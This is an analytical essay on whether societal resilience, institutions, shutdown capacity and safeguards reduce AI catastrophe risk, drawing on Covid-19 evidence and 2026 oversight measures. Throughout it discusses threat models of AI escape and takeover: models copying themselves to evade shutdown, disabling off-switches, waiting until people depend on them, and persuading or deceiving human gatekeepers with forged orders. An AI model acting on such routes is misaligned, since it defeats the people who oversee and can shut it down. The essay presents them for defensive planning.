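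*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the modelling by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores again had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, however, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. A high score may therefore mainly reflect that a country is rich and stable. But the two groups were small, so a real effect would be easy to miss. Of the index's six parts, early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to fewer deaths in 2021.

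Two of the three main studies therefore suggest that general political and social conditions matter at least as much as specific pandemic plans, while the Lancet study supports only the importance of trust and low corruption. This moderately supports Carlsmith's idea of backdrop capacity but offers little support for quick reforms, because effective government and public trust usually take a long time to build. Bollyky and colleagues do point to one faster case. During the West African Ebola epidemic, officials in Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on households, which helped rebuild trust while the outbreak continued.

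### Measuring readiness for AI

The Covid-19 results are directly relevant to the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues proposed to measure how well countries could cope with AI risks. In their trial on Australia, they found the Global Health Security Index useful, so the framework could share the index's weaknesses. They present the framework as a preliminary input to risk assessment and did not give Australia an overall score.

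Gandhi and colleagues suggest two main uses. A government could look for gaps to fix, and an AI developer could decide how strict its safeguards should be in each country. The Covid-19 evidence supports the first use more than the second. A list that reveals an empty vaccine store is useful even if the total score doesn't predict how well a country will perform. For the second use, they suggest that a model with some offensive cyber abilities might be a lower priority in a country with good cyber resilience. If the score were not predictive, the developer might relax its safeguards in a vulnerable country.

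The framework already includes some general conditions, such as whether public services are impartial and whether the government controls its territory. The Covid-19 studies suggest giving these conditions, along with trust and corruption, a lot of weight. The studies also suggest testing each indicator against real incidents. Cyberattacks are frequent enough that researchers could check within a few years whether high-scoring countries detect intruders sooner or restore services faster.

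No such check exists for loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to identify which capacities a society would need. The framework currently covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, so even a perfect score would provide little information about AI takeover.

### Whether a disaster would bring restraint

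Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would restrain AI even after a serious accident. He points out that Covid-19 did not stop risky virus research, including experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly, even though the pandemic killed millions of people and may have started with a laboratory accident. Since the pandemic did not stop a fairly small field of research, he sees little reason to expect a limited AI disaster to stop a far richer industry.

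The example is good evidence that people can respond energetically to a disaster without removing a possible cause of the next one. Governments closed borders and paid for vaccines at record speed. But President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* paused American federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind only in May 2025, more than five years after the virus began to spread. The order did not stop research funded by other countries or private companies.

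The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody has established that research caused Covid-19. People might act faster after a disaster that an AI system had clearly caused. But AI companies have much more money and political influence than virologists, and governments may think they need AI to compete with other countries. Yudkowsky's example is a good reason not to rely on a warning disaster to produce restraint, though restraint might still be possible if governments prepare the legal powers beforehand.

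### Responses to AI in 2026

Institutions responded to AI in 2026 without waiting for such a disaster. In September, leading companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Semafor described as "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

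On 3 December, officials from the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. These controls should monitor the models' alignment and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of each board meet by that date to review compliance.

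Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

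METR's first results show why access matters. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. But outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which it said could help other developers speed up.

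In Carlsmith's terms, auditors and evaluators improve risk evaluation, and the internal controls could count as safety progress. The board committees are a small step towards restraint. None of the milestones in the Reuters report would require a company to stop developing a model that its auditor considered dangerous.

### When a response is effective

A response is effective if it changes what happens. For an AI audit to prevent a catastrophe, the auditor has to find the danger, someone has to act in time, and the action has to be sufficient:

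P(audit prevents the catastrophe) = P(danger found) × P(someone acts in time | danger found) × P(action is sufficient | someone acts)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 80%, 50% and 60%, so the audit prevents the catastrophe 24% of the time. Better auditors who find the danger 95% of the time would increase that figure only to 28.5%. A legal duty to act that raises the second probability to 90% would increase it to about 43%, a gain roughly four times as large. But if auditors had almost no access and found the danger only 10% of the time, improving their access would be the priority.

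American policy on Covid-19 shows how a capable country can fail at the middle step. The United States had the highest score on the Global Health Security Index, but Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries in their study had lower mortality ratios. They blame differing policies between states, mixed public messages, and early rules that slowed the introduction of tests. New Zealand was among the most successful countries, and the researchers credit its leaders with coordinating many institutions, approving new tools quickly and persuading the public to support the measures.

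The numbers of auditors hired and deadlines met are easy to count, but they do not measure how effective AI oversight is. Better evidence would be a company delaying a model because an auditor raised a serious concern. An exercise could also provide evidence, by giving officials a realistic but fictional report that a model had escaped and measuring how long they took to find someone with the authority to disconnect it.

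### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which people lose control of their societies without any sudden emergency. Audits and emergency powers are less useful against this route, which depends on the quality of institutions more directly than the others do.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need people to spread them, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, companies and governments can treat people worse without losing much.

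Taxes are one example. If a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and a tenth of workers stop working in protest, it loses about 5% of its revenue. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 10% of revenue, the same protest costs the government 1%. Soldiers are another example, because human soldiers may refuse a government's orders to use violence against its citizens.

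Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the three systems can make one another worse. AI-run companies might use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour them, and AI-produced media might persuade people to accept those laws. Each step could look reasonable, because a company that refused to replace its managers with better AI might lose its customers, and a country that refused to make similar changes might fall behind its rivals. This could happen even if every AI followed its owner's instructions.

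Good institutions could interrupt this. Legislatures could tax AI profits and give everyone a share, courts could protect the rights of people who no longer have economic power, and election rules could limit the political use of AI. Children and retired people provide some precedent, since they keep many rights even though they do not work. But they live in societies where most voters are workers or expect to need a pension, so it is hard to know whether their protections would survive if hardly anyone worked.

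People have the most leverage now, before AI replaces them, to demand new protections, but the need for those protections will be clearer later. If institutions weaken in the meantime, waiting ten years could make reform much harder. The quality of institutions probably has a large effect on the risk of catastrophe by this route, although no study has measured it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical argument, and nobody has observed a society go through the whole process it describes.

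### The argument that resilience is neglected

Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions central for a different reason. They think advanced AI is transformative, but that the speed of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. A hospital, for instance, may need years to change its procedures after a useful AI becomes available. They oppose the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, which they call technological determinism. They think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

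They call resilience the most neglected defence in the announcement of their own research organisation, STABL, which will study AI's progress and the bottlenecks that limit its effects.

If bottlenecks slow the adoption of AI, institutions have more time to adapt, and even slow reforms become worth funding. But the same bottlenecks also slow defence. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI may also take years to replace its insecure computers. Criminals, or an AI acting against its developer's wishes, do not have to wait for the hospital's procedures to change. The argument that institutions have more time is therefore strongest for harms that spread through ordinary adoption of AI, such as people's gradual loss of influence, and weakest for attacks.

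Neglect is also only part of a case for funding something. The first money spent on a neglected problem often does more good than the last money spent on a popular one, but only if it can fund something useful. That is difficult with institutions, because researchers know quite well what a good one looks like but much less about how to create one.

### Capable institutions can do harm

More capable institutions would not necessarily reduce risk. A government that could enforce a halt to AI development could also run a national project to win the race, a course that Barnett and Scher rate as having a high risk of war, lock-in and loss of control. Public trust makes people more willing to follow health advice, but it could also make them believe a government that wrongly assured them its AI was safe.

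A government can control a pandemic very effectively without being accountable to its citizens. In the Covid-19 estimates that Bollyky and colleagues used, China had the lowest infection rate of any country, at about one per 1,000 people, and a country's level of democracy did not predict its infections. A government that is capable but unaccountable might use powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove.

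Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more capable government would lower the risk of AI catastrophe by four percentage points if it used its new powers to restrain developers, and raise it by three points if it used them to race. Strengthening the government would then reduce the risk on average only if the chance of restraint was above about 43%. Reforms differ in how easily a government could use them to race. It could use the power to take over data centres either to halt AI development or to speed it up. Independent courts, and auditors who can publish their findings, would do little to speed up a race and would make it harder to run one in secret.

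## Surviving a shutdown and recovering from a disaster

Even a government with the legal power to switch off a dangerous AI may hesitate if doing so would also cut off hospitals, shops and banks. The decision is easier in a society that can live without some of its networks, data centres or power supply for a few weeks. Its leaders would not have to outwit the AI if they acted while a shutdown could still stop it.

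### What a shutdown costs

A shutdown is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it causes:

chance the alarm is real × chance the shutdown works × harm of the catastrophe > harm of the shutdown

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Soon after the first warning, the evidence is weak, but the AI has not spread far. By the time the evidence is much better, a week later, the AI has copied itself so widely that a shutdown would probably miss some copies.

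| | Chance the alarm is real | Chance a shutdown works | Average deaths prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 2 | 2% | 50% | 1 million |
| Day 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 million |

If the shutdown itself would kill five million people, mainly through hunger and failed medical care, it is not worthwhile on either day. Waiting for better evidence does not help, because the shutdown becomes less effective during the wait. If reserves of food and medicine cut the death toll from the shutdown to 500,000, it is already worthwhile on day 2.

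However, 49 out of 50 alarms as weak as the one on day 2 would be false, and few leaders would accept 500,000 deaths on those odds. Early action is probably realistic only if a shutdown does far less harm than this, for instance because it affects only one region or one kind of system.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute recommends two forms of resilience. The first is keeping reserves of food, medicine and power, so that the harm from emergency shutdowns is bearable. The second is ensuring that people can always stop the machines an AI would need, so that losing control is "extremely costly" to reverse instead of "impossible".

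He thinks food is the easiest reserve to start with, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global disasters, although no state has acted on their findings. Losing electricity would be the most dangerous, since so much else depends on it, and losing natural gas in winter could also endanger cold countries. The public does not know whether existing government plans could cope with a nationwide shutdown.

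Reserves also have to last until people have removed the AI. If a city has food for ten days and the search for hidden copies takes thirty, officials may have to restore the networks while some copies remain, and the AI could start again. Ten days of food would still be enough for a brief shutdown if officials knew where the AI was running.

Countries may have a selfish reason to prepare. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that AI accidents may become a normal consequence of using AI, and that a country that handles them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Governments that accept this might pay for backup systems even if they don't believe an AI takeover is likely. But backups designed for ordinary accidents may rely on networks that a government would have to switch off in a takeover.

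### Whether preparation would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher claims that both forms of resilience would deter an AI planning to seize control. The AI would be less sure that its plan would work, and a threat to shut down its infrastructure would be more believable if people could survive the shutdown.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of taking over if nobody orders a shutdown, and a shutdown would stop 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that leaders would order one, it would put its own chance of success at about 79%. If good reserves raise the chance of a shutdown order to 80%, that estimate falls to about 47%. An AI that was fairly content with its present position might then decide against the attempt.

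As in Buterin's version of the argument, this would not deter an AI that had little to lose. An AI could also respond to a believable threat by disabling the switches first, or by waiting until people depended on it too heavily to turn it off. Deterrence also cannot prevent accidents in which no AI is planning anything, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher favours automatic cut-offs for such accidents, like the ones that halt trading when share prices crash. Reserves would reduce the harm from a cut-off but would not make the cut-off more likely, because no leader has to approve it.

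### Whether anyone could carry it out

A government willing to cut the power might be unable to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power fast enough to stop an escaped AI. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the machines running the AI. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup generators, which help hospitals survive a shutdown, can therefore also keep a dangerous AI running.

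Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They find that current proposals focus on who should decide to cut the power and neglect how to do it. Reserves that make the authorities more willing to cut the power achieve less if the authorities are unlikely to be able to do it in time. If they have a 10% chance of being able to, raising the chance that they are willing from 20% to 80% increases the chance of a successful cut from 2% to 8%. If they have a 70% chance of being able to, the same change increases it from 14% to 56%.

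No country is known to have tried a large-scale shutdown to prepare for an AI emergency. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days in 2011 to hinder protests. This is fairly good evidence that a government can order such a shutdown, but weak evidence about how much harm one would do today, because people depended on the internet much less then.

Recent exercises have mostly tested decisions and coordination. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which a simulated committee of senior American officials had to recommend a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, along with signs of foreign interference.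 The Irish government practised for a cyberattack combined with the loss of several undersea cables, according to The Journal.

GovEvents' *AI Interrupted* advertised a June 2026 exercise that came closer to measuring tolerance for disruption. It would test the minimum level of service that businesses and public bodies must maintain. But a tabletop exercise may not reveal that a hospital's emergency generator fails to start, or that its pharmacy cannot dispense drugs without a network connection. A town would learn more by disconnecting its public services for a weekend, with help standing by.

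### Limits that no intelligence can get round

The best way to keep loss of control reversible would be to use safeguards that even a superintelligence could not defeat. RAND researchers Geist and Moon have studied limits that apply to any intelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing security on such limits. They hope to make attacks slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, but do not promise a perfect defence.

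In their main example, two people exchange messages while a superintelligence tries to read them. As the AI becomes more capable, the defenders keep their keys offline, block radio signals, switch to stronger codes and finally use a one-time pad, which is a secret list of random digits as long as the message and used only once. The sender adds one digit from the pad to each digit of the message and drops any tens. An eavesdropper who sees a 7 cannot tell whether the message digit was 2 and the pad digit 5, or the message digit 4 and the pad digit 3. Every message of that length is equally consistent with what the eavesdropper sees, so greater intelligence or computing power would not help them work out which one was sent.

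Other codes are less certain to stay secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately over the internet, depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard to reverse. In 2022, researchers broke a newer method called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had passed early government tests. Codes in which both sides already share a key are probably more secure, because there are many different ways to scramble a message thoroughly. Replacing a broken method throughout the world's computers has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

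In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem must take to solve. Many other results about hard problems had relied on it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that those results may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not speed up every hard problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm still tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The result therefore doesn't threaten current encryption in practice, but it is a good reason not to treat a widely believed limit as proven.

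Gruetzemacher applies the idea to physical systems. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed a coded permission in their hardware, and large power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no software could override. He acknowledges that experts would first have to list everything that must remain true for people to regain control, and that no organisation is an obvious candidate to run such a project. Many of the measures would also achieve little unless most countries adopted them, since an AI could use robots built elsewhere.

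### People as a way in

Even perfect technical safeguards don't help if an AI can persuade someone to bypass them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, describes experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He often succeeded. The commentary also notes that human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards RAND discusses. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached computers that had no internet connection.

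Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that an AI's attempts at persuasion might fail or expose it, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of five officials, it would persuade all five about 0.03% of the time. If each official also had a 40% chance of reporting the attempt, at least one would report it about 92% of the time.

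The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because one convincing forged order might deceive all five officials. Even if the officials were independent, an AI that could try 1,000 sites protected this way without anyone raising the alarm would have about a 27% chance of getting into at least one. The commentary expresses doubt that people could protect every weapon, power plant and water supply in this way, especially if AI improves quickly and the work takes years. It also warns that a superintelligence might invent weapons that make the existing targets irrelevant.

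These objections are strongest against trying to protect everything, and weaker against having several people guard a few essential controls, such as those that launch nuclear weapons or restart a power station. According to the commentary, that part of the RAND report is more convincing, and such defences, if they worked, would protect against anyone's AI, including a model that criminals had downloaded and modified.

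### Surviving a catastrophe

If all these measures failed, some people might still survive and rebuild. In a 2020 essay, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. She judged it unlikely that any of them would lead directly to extinction within about a generation. Even after the worst disaster, the survivors could live on stored supplies while they learned to farm.

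Having many separate groups of survivors makes extinction less likely. If 100 isolated groups each have only a 5% chance of surviving, independently of one another, the chance that all of them die out is about 0.6%. But a hostile AI could search for the survivors. If its search cut each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance that all of them die out would rise to about 90%. Rodriguez's conclusions are therefore much more reassuring about a pandemic or a nuclear war started with AI's help than about a takeover by an AI that is trying to kill everyone.

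People could also survive a disaster without recovering from it. If the survivors lived in a few farming villages that an AI left alone, they would have permanently lost their influence over humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki count that loss as an existential catastrophe, even if the villagers live in comfort. To recover, people would have to be able to build some viable civilization of their own, though they would not have to rebuild today's institutions.

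For people to recover from an AI takeover, some of them must survive, the AI must lose control permanently, and the survivors must rebuild:

P(recovery) = P(some survive) × P(the AI loses control | some survive) × P(they rebuild | both)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 95%, 10% and 80%, which gives a 7.6% chance of recovery. If seed banks and printed manuals raised the last probability to 95%, the chance of recovery would rise only to about 9%. After an AI-assisted pandemic there may be no hostile AI to remove, in which case the middle probability is 100%. The same seed banks and manuals would then raise the chance of recovery from 76% to about 90%.

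In an intermediate case, people have stopped the AI but cannot be sure they have found every copy. Gruetzemacher notes that they could leave the networks off or replace the computers entirely, but he thinks they would be strongly tempted to turn the old systems back on. A society that had learned to live without those systems could wait longer before doing so.

### Facing AI a second time

A rebuilt society would probably develop advanced AI again, or find the old models. Gruetzemacher cites *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, a 2023 chapter by Haydn Belfield, for the view that the quality of a recovery affects later existential risk. Preserving knowledge and restoring democratic government would help, but a fast recovery that concentrated power in a few hands could leave people less able to change course.

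The survivors might be more careful if they understood that AI had caused the disaster. They might also have more time, since they would have to rebuild chip factories before training large models. But they could also be poorer, more violent and more suspicious of their neighbours, which could encourage a new AI race. Working computers and copies of old models might survive even if the researchers who knew how to test them did not. People could then use dangerous AI before they had relearned how to make it safe.

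The quality of recovery can matter as much as its probability. Suppose a hasty recovery is 90% likely to succeed but leaves a 40% chance of existential catastrophe when people next build advanced AI. Suppose also that a slower, more democratic recovery is only 60% likely to succeed but lowers that later risk to 10%. Either approach gives humanity a 54% chance of recovering and then avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI.

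The same reasoning applies to disasters that happen before anyone has built a dangerous AI. A nuclear war that destroyed the leading AI companies might delay the danger by decades, but the governments that emerged from the war would decide how carefully people developed AI afterwards. Planning for a good recovery from such a war could therefore lower the probability of a later AI catastrophe.

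## How robustness could raise the risk

If a nuclear war could delay advanced AI by decades, preventing the war may bring AI sooner. Preventing pandemics or making the world richer could do the same. Robustness might also make people less careful or give more people access to dangerous tools. It is therefore unclear whether robustness raises or lowers the risk of AI catastrophe, and by how much.

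### State risks and step risks

Whether an earlier arrival of AI is bad depends partly on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, of which AI is perhaps the clearest example, comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

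Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% annual chance of ending civilization until superintelligence arrives, and none afterwards.

| Superintelligence arrives in | Step risk from AI | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 10% | 12.7% |
| 20 years | 10% | 11.8% |
| 20 years | 15% | 16.7% |

Building the AI ten years earlier helps slightly if doing so is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but does harm if losing ten years of safety research makes it more dangerous. Even when it helps, the whole gain comes from reducing risks other than AI. The probability of AI catastrophe rises slightly, from 9.7% to 9.8%, because civilization is more likely to survive long enough to build the AI.

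Misuse is more like a state risk, because it lasts as long as AI can help people make weapons that society cannot yet stop. Faster work on defences shortens that period, but speeding up everything might not, because it would also bring the next dangerous ability sooner.

Bostrom thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, faster progress would leave less time to prepare and let developers build AI by brute force, with less understanding. His view depends on state risks being low compared with the step risk from AI. The summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei that astronomers see no alien civilizations, so something may usually destroy them. The cause is probably not AI that spreads through space, because we would see that too. If it is a danger that comes before AI, waiting is riskier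 than Bostrom thought. But civilizations may instead be rare because of an obstacle that humanity has already passed, for instance if life hardly ever begins.

### When general acceleration helps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make an economic case for speed. In their simplest model, the annual danger depends only on the level of technology, and civilization passes through each level once:

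cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (annual danger at that level × years spent there)

Doubling the speed of progress halves the years spent at each stage. This makes long-term survival more likely if the danger eventually fades, but if it never fades, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. In one example, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%. A disaster that returned the world to 1924 would lower it, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

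The result is less clear when the danger comes from change itself. Suppose the annual danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power, ζ. The time needed to reach a given level is inversely proportional to speed, so:

cumulative risk ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, and if ζ is 0.5, it cuts the risk by about 29%. A race in which developers skip safety tests suggests that ζ is above 1.

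Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, which widens the range of cases in which faster technological progress helps. But they assume that policy balances these costs and benefits well, and acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. They also give an example in which protection improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI resembles this example if learning to align a superintelligence takes fifteen years no matter how rich the world is.

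### A safer world can afford to wait

Robustness also weakens the case for hurrying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a model by Binder in which waiting makes AI safer but exposes people to other dangers. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. If the risk from AI, *r*, falls by about 10% a year, that happens when:

0.1 × *r* / (1 − *r*) = annual risk from other dangers

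If other dangers carry an annual risk of 0.1%, people should launch superintelligence once the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If better defences halve the other dangers, they should wait about seven years longer, until the AI risk is about 0.5%. A richer and more peaceful world might therefore have good reason to delay the launch, even if it could build superintelligence sooner.

This works only if the people who control the launch respond to the risks facing humanity. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of its own destruction would launch at an AI risk of about 9%. Better relations between states could lower that chance, but air filters probably would not.

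Bostrom's own analysis covers only people alive today, for whom ageing is the main danger. He assumes they have about 40 years left on average, which implies a roughly 2.5% annual risk of death. Under the same rule, they should accept an AI risk of about 20%. Pandemic and nuclear defences barely change that calculation, because most people die of other causes.

### Whether disasters have slowed AI

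Covid-19 is the best recent test of whether a disaster slows AI, and it did not visibly do so. The *2021 AI Index Report*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that AI hiring and private investment both grew in 2020. Total global investment in AI, including mergers and public offerings, rose 40% to $67.9 billion, after rising 12% the year before, according to The National's *5 takeaways from Stanford's new AI Index*. One small sign of weakness was that AI's share of job postings fell in the United States, the only one of six countries where it did, though Stanford HAI thought a maturing job market might also explain the fall.

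*Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* reports that computer science researchers lost less time than those in most fields because they depend less on physical laboratories. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* found that research time had largely recovered by January 2021, but that scientists were starting fewer new projects, with a similar decline across fields. Some delay may therefore have come later. We also can't know whether investment would have grown even faster without the pandemic.

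A far deadlier pandemic could close chip factories and power stations, which Covid-19 did not. War could slow AI development or speed it up. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips, but the Second World War sped up computing. Britain built the Colossus machines to break German codes, and the American army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells. Clare also remarks that tension between great powers may speed up work on defences, which adds to the uncertainty.

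Even if a disaster did delay AI, the delay might not make AI safer. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth for each year of safety research, a year's delay lowers it to 9%. But if the disaster also strains international relations enough to raise AI risk by a tenth, as in Ord's sketch about climate change, the risk is 9.9%. The net reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, and safety research might also stop during the delay.

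### Risk compensation

People who feel protected may take more risks. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people aim for a certain level of risk, so they behave more dangerously when given a safety device. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper mainly about language models, cites a study linking helmet mandates in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. It also describes the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules as finding that riskier driving partly offset the protection of seatbelts.

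Estimates of the offset vary widely. Peltzman concluded that the offset was almost complete, so the rules had not reduced road deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that wearing seatbelts reduced deaths in the United States, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully.

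A complete offset would leave the risk unchanged. To raise it, people have to more than cancel the protection:

new risk = old risk × (1 − protection) × (1 + increase in risky behaviour)

A measure that makes each risky act 40% less dangerous raises the total risk only if the number of risky acts grows by more than 67%. For a measure that makes each act 10% less dangerous, the threshold is about 11%. Protection is therefore most likely to backfire when it is weak but people believe it is strong.

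Compensation also requires the people taking the risk to notice the protection. An AI company is unlikely to train a model faster because a school has bought air filters. But it might release a model sooner if a government advertised a national system for shutting down rogue AI. If the company launches as soon as it estimates that the risk has fallen to 5%, better protection makes the launch earlier without making it safer.

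Robustness may also raise a different kind of risk from the one it reduces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biological and cyber defences cut the risk from misuse from 3% to 2%, and politicians then relax rules on AI companies, which raises the risk of takeover from 10% to 12%. The total risk rises by about one percentage point, even though the defences worked as intended.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar problem between a company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules can backfire, but suitable standards for both companies produce better safety and performance than no rules. The same problem could arise with society's defences, which the model does not cover, if developers treated other people's precautions as a substitute for their own.

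Some people use protective measures as an argument against slowing AI. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner to argue for managing risks instead of slowing progress. Toner prefers adaptation to nonproliferation, and Vermeer recommends better preparedness while opposing a halt. But Buterin wants both stronger defences and slower progress towards superintelligence, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends AI governance alongside work on all other sources of existential risk. These policy disagreements are not evidence that any government has regulated AI less because its society had become more resilient, and defences are still so incomplete that governments have had little improvement to react to.

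### "A Climb to Armageddon"

Protection could do harm even if nobody became careless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, a philosophy paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

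1. A serious AI failure is certain. Their suggested threshold is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The argument does not cover every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not help the instruments become more dangerous.

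A believer in robustness can most easily reject the third premise. Respirators do not make AI more powerful, and in most cases they do not delay its first failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures to limit damage, such as developing antivirals, unless these encourage faster AI development. Hardening is a more difficult case, because a secure network might stop a clumsy AI from escaping this year, so that the first serious escape comes from a stronger AI three years later.

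If the third premise holds for hardening, the second may still fail, because the harm depends on society as well as on the AI. Suppose the first failure would kill four million people today. Defences postpone it until AI is powerful enough to kill six million, but also save half of those people. Three million die, so the defences were worthwhile. They would break even if they saved a third:

share of people that defences must save = 1 − (deaths from early failure / deaths from late failure)

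If the later failure is a takeover by a superintelligence, defences may save hardly anyone, and the second premise is much more plausible.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that efforts to limit damage can keep up with growing danger, because these efforts depend on fallible people and undoing harm requires much more precision than causing it. Throwing a stone into a pond, for example, is much easier than stopping the ripples. They add that even a stable balance between harm and protection will eventually fluctuate the wrong way. These are good reasons not to expect perfect protection, but robustness only has to save enough people to make up for the delay, unless the possible harm grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues also allow that fixing handles to a cliff could be a great idea, since a climber could use them to avoid falling and grab them if she fell. Many background conditions are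 similar in that they can both help prevent a catastrophe and limit the damage if one happens.

The first premise is also doubtful. If defences cut the chance that the failure ever happens from 100% to 60%, but it would then kill six million people instead of four million, expected deaths still fall from 4 million to 3.6 million. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. Whether it can is disputed, but failure isn't certain just because this is difficult.

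Focusing on the first failure can also be misleading. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. They reply that AI failures, unlike these attacks, may not be independent, because an early one could lead people to prevent a later one.

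That possibility is the best reason to worry about stopping small failures. But people may not learn the right lesson from a disaster, as Yudkowsky's example of virus research suggests. A network that records a failed escape attempt could provide the same warning without any deaths, if its owner has to report the attempt.

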